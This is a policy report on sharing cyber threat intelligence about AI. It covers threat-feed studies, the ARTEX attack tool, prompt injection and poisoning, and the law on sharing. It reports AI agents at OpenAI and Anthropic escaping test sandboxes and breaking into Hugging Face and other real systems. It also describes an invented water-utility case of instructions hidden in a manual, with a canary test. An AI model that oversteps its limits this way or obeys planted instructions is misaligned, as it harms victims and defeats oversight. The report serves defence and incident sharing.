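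In September 2025, CISA promised to keep AIS online even if the 2015 Act lapsed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). CISA agreed to weigh the system's costs against its benefits and told the auditors it expected to finish by 30 June 2026. It was also working on a strategy to recruit participants and planned to make AIS part of a broader exchange platform.

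### Overlap, delay and errors in threat feeds

Researchers have examined the data itself more closely than the auditors did. Li, Dunn and colleagues (*Reading the Tea Leaves*, 2019) collected 47 lists of suspicious network addresses and eight lists of malicious files every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included free public lists, a paid service that combines many suppliers, and a platform where companies exchange data through Facebook.

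Most entries appeared on only one list. Among lists of machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% of addresses were unique to one source. For machines that try to guess passwords, the share was 88%, and for the other kinds of threat it was over 97%. The file lists overlapped even less, with most pairs sharing about 1% of their entries or fewer. An earlier set of address data, from 2016, showed similar results.

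Low overlap can mean that each source covers a different part of the internet, which is a good reason to pool them. It can also mean that all of them together miss most of what is going on. To find out, Li and colleagues used a "network telescope", a block of over 16 million largely unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so traffic to them reveals who is scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning machines, and all the scanning lists combined contained less than 2% of them. The lists included only about 10% even of the machines that had probed more than 10,000 of the addresses in a day.

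The lists also contained mistakes. Of the 47 address lists, 33 included at least one address that had not been reachable on the internet in the week before it was listed, although some suppliers may include such addresses on purpose. Twenty-one of the lists included addresses belonging to popular websites, such as GitHub and Dropbox. Larger lists were not consistently faster or more accurate than smaller ones.

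Paying more does not solve the coverage problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared some 420,000 indicators from 2013 to 2018 from two leading commercial services. Services of this class cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 hacking groups that both companies claimed to follow, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators, depending on the type, appeared in both services. When both listed the same indicator, the slower company was about a month behind on average.

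The comparison favoured the companies, because the researchers treated each indicator as valid for 360 days, which gave matches plenty of time to appear. But they could link only about 30% of the indicators to a hacking group under a common name, because each company makes up its own names for the groups.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. They were less bothered by missing indicators than one might expect, and wanted a small, well-chosen selection of intelligence that did not waste their analysts' time. They used it to brief managers and understand attackers as well as to block traffic. Most judged their suppliers by informal impressions. The sample is too small to represent the whole market, but the answers suggest that a centre could lose members by sending them more data.

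Neither study measured what members of a sector centre tell each other in confidence. A victim's account of how an intruder got in may be far more accurate than an automatically compiled list, or it may arrive too late to be useful. The studies do show how little any one supplier sees, and a centre that buys and redistributes commercial feeds will pass on their gaps and errors.

### The obstacles that GAO counted

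The 2023 audit by GAO approached the subject through interviews. Its auditors asked 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies open-ended questions about what hindered sharing, sorted the answers into categories and reported those that at least seven of the 21 had named:

| Obstacle | Bodies that named it |
|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | 13 |
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 13 |
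| Information arrives late | 10 |
| Too little voluntary sharing | 9 |
| Information that recipients cannot act on | 9 |
| Weak relationships | 8 |

These figures count the organisations that mentioned each problem and don't measure how much harm it did. Fourteen of the 21 organisations were federal agencies. The other seven were the E-ISAC, the MS-ISAC and five councils that represent infrastructure owners or state and local governments, so no individual company explained why it withheld information. Only nine of the 21 named weak voluntary sharing, the problem the economic models focus on. An AI centre that solved this problem could still fail because it lacked analysts or because its best material was secret.

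Secrecy can make sharing expensive as well as difficult. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of infrastructure companies. It shared none in 2024 because it had decided that any likely success would not justify the cost of the technology and staff.

GAO made two recommendations, and its website lists both as open. It asked CISA to compare existing sharing methods, and classes that recommendation as partially addressed. It also asked the Office of the National Cyber Director to measure the outcomes of eight federal sharing initiatives, not just whether agencies had completed them. The office accepted the finding but disagreed with the recommendation. In December 2024, its officials described plans to include outcome measures in the 2026 version of their strategy's implementation plan.

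### Attacks prevented

Researchers can easily calculate volume, overlap and delay from the feeds. Prevention is harder to measure because it depends on what members did with a warning and what the attacker would otherwise have achieved. If a bank's mail filter blocks a false invoice that another bank reported, the log records a success, but it doesn't show whether a clerk would have opened the file or whether another program would have stopped it anyway.

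Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, noted that few empirical studies had examined how well shared data helps to mitigate attacks. Their own tool, CTI-Lense, also assesses the data rather than its effect on attacks, measuring the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of STIX records from public sources.

Arrests and convictions are another possible benefit of sharing. Companies that go to the police hope to see the culprits punished and recover some of their losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. But the Justice Department does not track how often information shared under the 2015 Act helps a prosecution. Senior prosecutors told the inspectors general that they could not recall a case that used it as evidence, though it may still have given investigators leads.

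Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading. Firms that join a centre probably already spend more on security, which would make membership look more effective than it is. They may also detect more break-ins, which would hide some of its benefit. Another difficulty, based on the models of Gordon and colleagues, is that members might use the help to save money and have as many breaches as before.

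The decline of the MS-ISAC offers a better test. The local bodies in Washington State lost their membership because of the state's budget, not their own security decisions. Researchers could compare attacks on these bodies, before and after the loss, with attacks on similar towns in states that stayed. They would have to account for other cuts in the same budget and use attack records from outside the MS-ISAC, because towns that have left may no longer report to it.

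## What threat intelligence about AI contains

Sector centres built their routine around evidence such as the file, network address and victim's account left by a false invoice. An AI centre would receive less tidy material. Some reports would concern criminals or spies who use AI to break into ordinary computers. Others would concern attacks on AI systems themselves, through prompt injection, data poisoning, tampered model files or the theft of weights. Since the summer of 2026, AI agents have also broken into other companies' systems without being told to.

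| | Attacks that use AI | Attacks on AI systems | Harm by agents that nobody ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can observe | Rapid scans and sign-ins, new accounts and permissions | Hidden text, an altered model file, strange output | Actions outside the task, use of credentials that the agent was never given |
| Who sees it first | The victim, a cloud company, or the developer whose model the attacker uses | The organisation that runs the system, or a researcher | The victim, or the developer if its staff read the logs |
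| Who can act | Owners of the targets; model developers, who can close accounts | The system's owner and supplier | The developer, which can stop the agent, and the victim |
| How long the information lasts | Days for addresses, longer for methods | Minutes for a prompt's wording, years for stolen weights | Until the developer changes the model or its surroundings; longer for the failed safeguard |

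### Attacks that use AI

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (20 November 2026) describes two such campaigns. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. In June, investigators found that attackers had set several AI agents to work on malware. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tested them against different security products and reported the results.

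A town's water department can act on the February case by changing its passwords and requiring a second proof of identity, which it should have done anyway. The June case matters mostly to makers of security software, who can check whether their products still detect the programs. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes what appears to be the same operation, discovered on 2 June. It judges that people still ran the operation and used AI mainly to coordinate the work and support experiments. Because "AI-powered" is evidently a loose label, analysts who pass on such a case should record which steps the AI carried out and how they know.

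The largest case of 2026 involves ARTEX, a tool for penetration testing. Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. A developer known as "Autumn-27" put ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

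According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, attackers had used the tool since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies, governments and others. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took personal information that financial institutions held about some 67,000 people. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had broken into American telecommunications companies.

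ARTEX sends hundreds of requests to a website in search of hidden pages, and tests within a second what a stolen password allows it to do. The FBI expects this traffic to set off alarms, but doubts that defenders will have time to coordinate before the attacker has finished.

Lists of addresses help less against ARTEX than they did with the false invoice. Operators control ARTEX through a web page, or console, and every copy displays the same small icon, which makes the consoles easy to count. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and only 1,458 lasted 30 days or more. A town that waits two weeks for the MS-ISAC's public reports could therefore get a list of addresses that mostly no longer work. Attackers can also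 replace a blocked address within minutes.

The count has weaknesses. It includes a console twice if it moves to a new address, and many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. It also comes from security companies that sell alternatives to lists of indicators. Even so, the number of new consoles clearly rose, from fewer than ten per week in August to between 900 and 1,300 per week after 8 October, the day somebody posted an English translation and the developer withdrew the code.

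The ARTEX program runs on the attacker's own server, so a victim will not find it on the affected machines. Fingerprints are still somewhat useful, because the FBI also saw attackers install well-known remote-control programs after breaking in.

Organisations other than the victim sometimes detect an attack first. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems, which exist only to attract attackers, recorded what were probably ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents were searching for credentials to commercial AI models, and the attackers used stolen credentials to pay for further searches. Amazon could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere. This is a new problem for analysts, because an attacker's logs may now contain a model's mistaken claims of success.

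A model developer can see an attack being prepared, because the requests pass through its servers, and it can close the attacker's account. But on the ARTEX systems that investigators examined, attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which showed no safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines, the developer can't see the requests.

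The FBI's notice came about three months after the earliest attacks it mentions and five weeks after the developer withdrew the code. Amazon published its findings on the same day as the FBI, and Microsoft followed on 25 November. Such reports can help a bank prepare, for instance by checking the supplier portals and forgotten services that ARTEX is good at finding, but they come too late to help during a three-hour intrusion.

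The FBI's wording also changed. The original text stated that an attack involving customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted a version on 19 November in which the attack had led only to attempted sign-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* repeated the stronger claim. A centre that copies an alert into its own feed must also copy the corrections, or its members will respond to account access that nobody has confirmed.

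Rumour is a related problem. The notice came out during a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation authority, and people could easily have assumed a connection. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of one, which a centre could usefully have told its members that weekend.

### Attacks on AI systems

These attacks leave traces where security staff don't usually look. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the federal standards agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that the usual monitoring of networks, computers and logins may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. For example, monitoring may miss an agent emailing a customer list to a stranger because the agent uses a valid password and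 the company's own mail server.

To recognise prompt injection, the agent's owner needs a record of what the agent read as well as what it did. This evidence can disappear quickly if the hidden instruction was on someone else's web page. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* points out that the page's owner may change or delete it. Investigators then cannot reconstruct what the agent saw.

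Researchers have often been the first to find such weaknesses. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's office assistant hand over private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had already fixed it and knew of no affected customers. Because the assistant ran on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft could protect every customer at once. A utility that built its own agent from a downloaded model and open-source code would first have to hear about such a flaw and then fix it itself.

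Data poisoning is slower and harder to see. In a public case in 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and the company withdrew it within a day. A careful attacker would instead leave a model that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 doctored documents were enough to plant such a trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that someone could plant dangerous behaviour with so few documents. Whoever holds the training data can look for the documents, and a warning stays useful for as long as people run the model.

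Existing threat-sharing systems handle tampered model files better than other AI threats. In February 2024 the software company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Some ran the attacker's code as soon as a user loaded the file. Everyone who downloads such a model gets the same file, so a digital fingerprint identifies it exactly, and the website can delete it. A centre could send a warning about the file through the same feed it uses for other cyber threats.

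When a model's weights are stolen, defenders have little to block. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, somebody posted them on a public forum. A developer may notice an unusually large transfer, or may learn of the loss only when a copy turns up, and it cannot recall the copies. The news is still useful to other companies, because a bank that relies on the stolen model should assume that attackers are privately testing attacks on their own copy.

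Many of these cases produce no indicators for an indicator feed to distribute. On 28 August 2026, a news site reported that attackers could run code inside large companies' networks through the instruction files that AI agents read. SOCRadar's *AI Agent Instruction Files Let Attackers Execute Code Inside Fortune 500 Networks* (2026), an entry in a commercial feed, lists no indicators from that report, so a member relying on the automatic feed would have received only a headline.

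### Agents that attack without orders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off certain safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, an internal software store, and then broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test problems.

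The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). SC Media reports that they took 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

Most of the dates below come from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, as reported in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The events of 13 May and September come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

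| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task manages to write files into the software store, which other agents later use to exchange messages |
| 13 May | Agents use two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the store. OpenAI repairs it, deletes the messages and reports a flaw to the store's maker |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
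| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI connects attacks on its own systems with its hacking tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learns that it already has, because of the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| September | An outside researcher discovers the probing of 13 May |

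Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to find out about the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days after it began, describes an attack by an autonomous AI agent system, which the company said it had detected using its own AI. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether the attacker had rented or downloaded it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

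Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, put the first contact at about 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder and three other people. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI had already written on 16 July to ask whether the attack affected it. OpenAI told Satter and colleagues that their article contained inaccuracies but did not say which. In both accounts, OpenAI recognised its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly.

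Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The probing of 13 May came 59 days before the break-in, and Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found it about four months later. He believes catching it in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told reporters that the probing went beyond what its report described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders published them.

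A centre might have shortened the delay. By 4 July OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into its own software, and by 13 July Hugging Face had seen an AI agent break into its systems. An analyst with both reports could have called OpenAI a week before it worked out the connection. But OpenAI would have had to report its own incident to someone besides the software's maker, and a company that thinks it has a broken server has no obvious reason to do so.

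Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar cases, in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and SC Media reports that the package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

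These cases have no criminal to identify, and often no product to repair. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it should not have reached, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that tested a boundary and failed. The probing of Hugging Face in May was one such near miss.

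On 4 August, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations published a proposal for confidential reports of such events, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). NIST is also looking at what companies need to share about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST may deal with malfunctions and unintended actions separately from attacks, because a system can do damage without being hacked.

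### Prompts, behaviour and failed safeguards

A file fingerprint is easy to evade but almost never gives a false alarm. A filter for malicious prompts is also easy to evade, and it gives false alarms more often. If a hidden instruction has ten words and the attacker can choose among five synonyms for each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions with the same meaning, and a filter that looks for the exact text of one will miss the rest. Changing the word order or translating the instruction into another language produces still more versions.

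The filter could look for similar meanings instead, but it would then also flag harmless text. A pump manual is full of commands, and "disregard the previous reading" may be a legitimate one. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 documents a month, ten of which contain a malicious instruction. If the filter catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless documents, staff would get nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones each month, and would soon stop reading them.

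The wording of a malicious request may not look suspicious. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes attackers who built their platform around neutral verbs instead of openly malicious ones. Each request looked harmless, and the agents that carried it out lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose.

Behaviour is harder to disguise, though not impossible. The Hacker News mentions sign-in attempts exactly one second apart as a sign of ARTEX, but an attacker could remove that sign by adding random pauses. It also mentions an application that grants itself new credentials, which is harder to avoid because an intruder who wants to stay needs some way back in. A warning about the second pattern should therefore stay useful for longer, and should also help detect other tools that work the same way.

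Anthropic similarly found that, among people who misused its models, the techniques they asked for distinguished the most dangerous users, but the product they used to reach the model did not. It expects the techniques to become less useful for this as more attackers ask for the same ones. It thinks a better clue will then be the software that an attacker builds around a model to link the stages of an attack, as in an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025.

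A report on the safeguard that failed can be even more useful, because it still applies however the attacker words the prompt. If an agent can send email to any address, any attacker whose prompt succeeds can steal data by email. A utility that limits the agent to known addresses blocks that route for all 9.8 million versions. SC Media recommends telling other companies exactly how an attack happened and which safeguards failed, so that they can test their own agents.

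Sharing descriptions of failed safeguards has limits. AI agents at different companies may have different tools and permissions, so a safeguard that failed at one may not exist at another. A description also helps attackers who find a company that has not yet fixed the weakness. Traditional indicators are still the quickest way to search last month's logs for an intruder.

### MITRE ATLAS

People have to use the same names for techniques before they can compare them, and at present they don't. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that, under a recent executive order, federal agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where others write AI. The FBI's notice therefore describes "SI agents", so a search for "AI agent" would miss the notice.

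MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains two catalogues of attack techniques. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and the FBI used it to sort what attackers did with ARTEX. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) covers attacks on AI. It groups techniques by the attacker's purpose at each stage, numbers each technique, and includes case studies from real attacks and researchers' demonstrations.

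MITRE ATLAS, for example, labels prompt injection AML.T0051. If a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Texas each use that label for a case, a computer can match the two cases even if one wrote "hidden instructions" and the other "hijacked chatbot". Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* also lists newer techniques that involve agents. They include stealing credentials through an agent's tools (AML.T0098), which Akamai dates to 2026, and "AI Agent Clickbait" (AML.T0100), which uses web pages and documents designed to steer an agent's decisions. Akamai sells protection for companies whose staff use AI, so it has an interest in calling these techniques more urgent than attacks on the models themselves, but it is probably right about utilities that buy their AI and don't train any.

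A reader can learn little about a particular case from a number. AML.T0051 covers both a prank on a shop's chatbot and an attack on a power company, so a record also needs the agent's permissions and the result. Both catalogues also assume an adversary. An analyst could use ATT&CK's terms to describe most of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, such as using stolen credentials, but would have to put the causes, such as disabled safeguards and a flawed sandbox, elsewhere in the record.

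In October 2024 MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, which it developed with more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and FS-ISAC. An organisation can submit an incident through a website, and MITRE removes identifying details before the scheme's members see it. Those who submit incidents are considered for membership, an incentive that CISA's free indicator service lacks. The AI-ISAC would overlap considerably with this scheme, because it would also collect AI security reports from banks, hospitals and technology companies.

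### A sample record

In an invented case, a water utility that serves 80,000 people uses an AI agent to plan maintenance. The agent reads equipment manuals, changes the maintenance schedule and emails suppliers, but it cannot operate the pumps. On Monday 9 November 2026, an engineer downloads a revised pump manual from the supplier's website. Somebody has hidden instructions in the manual.

The agent reads the manual at 2:10 on Tuesday morning and follows the instructions. It postpones the inspection of two pumps by six months and emails a list of the utility's equipment to an outside address. At 9:30 on Thursday, a supervisor asks why the inspection crew has no work that day and finds the change. Nobody yet knows whether the attacker altered the manual on the supplier's website or elsewhere, or how many other utilities have a copy.

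The utility reports the case to its centre. In the record below, any member may have "shareable" information and pass it to security staff elsewhere. Only the recipients named in the last column may have "restricted" information. "Withheld" information does not leave the utility, except for the utility's name, which the centre's staff know.

| Field | Content | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Prompt injection through a supplier's document (AML.T0051) | Shareable | Others can find similar cases, and it identifies nobody |
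| Victim's sector | Water | Shareable | Other water utilities will know that the case concerns them |
| Victim's name | The utility's name | Withheld | It adds nothing that others need to defend themselves, and could attract more attackers |
| Time | Second week of November; staff noticed after two days | Shareable | The delay shows how long such a change can go unseen; exact times could help the attacker recognise the victim |
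| Agent's permissions | Read manuals, change the schedule, send email | Shareable | Members can compare their own agents |
| Result | Two inspections postponed, an equipment list sent out | Shareable | Members know what to look for in their own schedules and mail |
| Safeguards that failed | No approval needed to postpone an inspection; email allowed to any address | Shareable, once the utility has fixed them | Members can correct the same settings without seeing the prompt |
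| Safeguard that worked | The agent had no connection to the pump controls | Shareable | It gives other utilities a reason to keep the two apart |
| Manual's title, version and fingerprint | Details of the altered file | Restricted | For the supplier and owners of the same pump, who need to find their copies; the supplier may be a victim too |
| Agent product and model | Names and versions | Restricted | For the product's maker and the model's developer, until they know whether other customers are exposed |
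| Hidden instructions | Exact text | Restricted | For the same two companies and the centre's analysts; the text might work on other agents |
| Outside email address | The address that received the list | Restricted | For members, who can search their mail; wider circulation would tell the attacker to change it |
| Equipment list | Models and locations of pumps | Withheld | It would help someone plan a physical or digital attack |
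| Full log of the agent's work | Everything it read and did that week | Withheld | It contains staff names and possibly passwords; investigators can ask for extracts |
| Attacker | Unknown | Shareable | It discourages guesses |

The fields that would protect the most utilities can be shared. A member can check in an afternoon, without the hidden text, whether its agent is allowed to postpone inspections without approval. The file's fingerprint is also useful in this case, unlike in most cases of prompt injection, because the attacker planted the same file for many readers.

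Details that are safe to share separately can identify the victim when combined. If only one water utility in a state is known to use an AI maintenance agent, a record that mentions water, November and the state would be enough to identify it, so the record leaves out the state and the number of customers. The centre's analyst has to decide what to leave out, because the utility may not know what neighbouring utilities have told newspapers.

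Withholding the instructions prevents other members from trying them on their own agents. The centre could instead send out a harmless imitation, such as a manual with a hidden line that asks the agent to write the word "blue" in the maintenance log. If the word appears, the agent follows instructions it finds in documents, and the member needs to fix that. The SAFE proposal includes reusable tests of this sort. An agent that passes may still be vulnerable, since the next attacker will use different words.

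The format also needs work. STIX, the standard for threat records, has fields for the fingerprint and the email address, and any member's software can read them. The agent's permissions and the failed safeguards would have to go into free text, or into an extension that the centres and their software suppliers must first agree on. Until they agree, someone at each utility has to read those details, which are the most valuable part of the record, and decide what to change.

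## Legal protection for sharing, and duties to report

If the water utility sends a centre its record of the altered pump manual, others could use the record against it. Customers might sue over the leaked equipment list, a newspaper might request the record from a public agency, and a regulator might ask why an AI agent could postpone inspections on its own. The 2015 Act addresses most of these risks for companies that choose to share threat data. Separate laws require some companies to report incidents.

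### What companies may share

The 2015 Act allows companies to share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with one another and with the federal government, provided that they do so to protect computer systems or the information in them. Every protection in the Act depends on those two terms. Their definitions now sit in section 650 of the US Code's title on domestic security, according to PolicyRisk's *§1501 Definitions* (2026). An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

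| Category in the Act | Example |
|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | An ARTEX agent's search for hidden pages on a bank's website |
| A way to defeat a security control or exploit a vulnerability | Code that gets into a mail server through an unfixed flaw |
| A vulnerability, or odd activity that suggests one | A weakness in a company's internal software store |
| A way to trick a legitimate user into helping the attacker | The false invoice that the bank clerk opened |
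| Malicious command and control | The address from which an attacker steers a program |
| Actual or potential harm from an incident | A description of the customer records that an attacker took |
| Any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure | The fingerprint of the malicious file |

The list covers much more than what security staff call indicators, since it includes vulnerabilities and descriptions of damage, but the information must be "necessary". The bank can share the invoice and its fingerprint, but the clerk's whole mailbox would be more than anyone needs to recognise the attack.

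Most of the categories depend on the definition of a "cybersecurity threat", which is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Congress excluded any action that the First Amendment protects as free speech or that "solely involves" breaking a consumer product's terms of service.

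A defensive measure is a device, procedure, signature or other technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. The bank's mail-filter rule is one, and so is a setting that makes the utility's agent ask for approval before it postpones an inspection. The definition leaves out measures that destroy or seriously harm someone else's system without permission, so a company could not claim protection for sharing a program that wipes an attacker's server.

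Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows is about a specific person and that does not directly relate to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024), written with the Justice Department, applies the rule to a fraudulent email. The sender's address and the message text normally relate to the threat, so the company can keep them, but it should normally remove the recipients' names and addresses.

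Federal agencies appear to have handled personal data properly so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) reports that recent inspectors' reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. GAO found that all seven agencies responsible for the Act had written the privacy guidelines it requires. But those reviews covered a system that mostly carries network addresses and file fingerprints. Records of AI misuse often consist of conversations, and a week of an agent's logs may contain the names of customers, employees and patients, so a company would have to read or filter far more text to comply with the Act.

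### The protections and their conditions

Courts must dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure as the Act prescribes. This protection applies however companies send the information to each other. When a company shares with the federal government, it is protected only if it uses the DHS-run process, which includes Automated Indicator Sharing, or fits a narrow exception, such as a conversation with its own regulator about a threat. A bank that emails an FBI agent directly may lose this protection from lawsuits, though it keeps the Act's other protections.

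That condition would affect the AI-ISAC because CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI office, already has voluntary agreements with leading AI companies to evaluate their models. A developer that told CAISI about an attack would probably also have to send the same facts through DHS to be sure of protection from lawsuits.

The Act also removes the antitrust risk when competitors exchange threat data or help each other investigate an attack. They still may not fix prices, divide up customers or organise a boycott.

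Journalists and competitors can use the Freedom of Information Act to request documents from a federal agency but not from FS-ISAC, which is a private body. The 2015 Act exempts shared indicators from disclosure under federal and state public-records laws. If the 2015 Act expired, older exemptions for trade secrets and some critical-infrastructure information would still apply, but a company would have to work out which of its records they covered. Members of a centre inside DHS would therefore have more to lose than members of FS-ISAC if the Act expired.

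Regulators may not use shared indicators to take action against a company's lawful activities. They may use the indicators to write better cybersecurity rules, and they can still act on facts they learn elsewhere, such as from an inspection. Prosecutors have more freedom because the Act allows the government to use shared data in cases of computer crime, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

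Companies that share information also keep legal protection for their trade secrets and the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, considers the Act's override of conflicting state laws especially important because it spares companies from checking the rules of every state where they operate.

These protections do not cover the incident itself. The utility's customers could still sue it for letting an agent email an equipment list to a stranger, though not for sending the record to a centre. The Act does not require companies to share information. According to Lawfare, it does require federal agencies to share what they know in good time, including classified information with people who have the right clearance.

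### Three AI cases under the Act

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, adds that the official guidance of November 2025 does not mention AI. A company's lawyer therefore has to apply definitions from 2015 to each new kind of incident.

The malicious instructions hidden in the pump manual fit the definition well. They are a way of getting around the utility's controls, and they harmed the confidentiality of its equipment list and the integrity of its maintenance schedule. The Act isn't limited to computer code, so an attack written in ordinary English can qualify. It is less certain that the instructions fit the category for tricks on a "user with legitimate access", because Congress presumably had people in mind rather than software agents, but the utility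 does not need that category.

Other prompts are more doubtful. If a customer persuades a public chatbot to write a racist poem, the customer has broken the terms of service but has not obtained any data or damaged any system, so the exclusion for consumer terms probably applies. If the prompt switches off a safeguard and another attacker could use it to steal data, the developer has a better argument that the prompt describes a vulnerability.

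Distillation falls between these cases. A rival sends a model a very large number of questions, possibly through ordinary paid accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. The developer may see this as theft, but the model is answering questions as designed, so it is unclear whether the rival has attacked the "confidentiality" of anything. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions and coordinated accounts.

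If an intruder poisons a utility's pump records to mislead its model, the Act clearly covers a description of the attack, because the intruder has damaged the integrity of stored data without permission. The utility could share the altered entries and explain how to find them. It could not assume that the Act protects the release of the entire dataset, since most of the records would not be necessary to identify the attack.

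The position is less clear when somebody puts doctored documents on a public website for AI developers to collect. That person had every right to edit the website, and publishing text is often protected speech, but planting a hidden trigger in somebody else's model looks like an unauthorised effort to damage it. A developer would have a stronger claim to protection if it described the finished model instead of the documents. The Act's definition of a vulnerability covers an attribute of software that helps to defeat a security control. A model that ignores its safeguards when given a certain phrase has such an attribute, and nobody has to prove who planted it. A model that merely produces bad forecasts because of an honest mistake in its training data would probably fall outside the Act.

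The Act does not require a human culprit, so it applies even though nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. For Hugging Face, the event had every feature of an ordinary break-in, and the company could share the details under the Act with confidence.

OpenAI's side of the event is harder to classify. The Act covers the flaws in the software store because they were vulnerabilities. But the most useful lesson for other developers might be that an impossible task led an agent to look for a way out, or that staff had switched off certain safeguards. OpenAI could argue that these facts are attributes of a threat, the last category in the table, though a court might decide that they describe how a company ran an experiment and so fall outside the Act.

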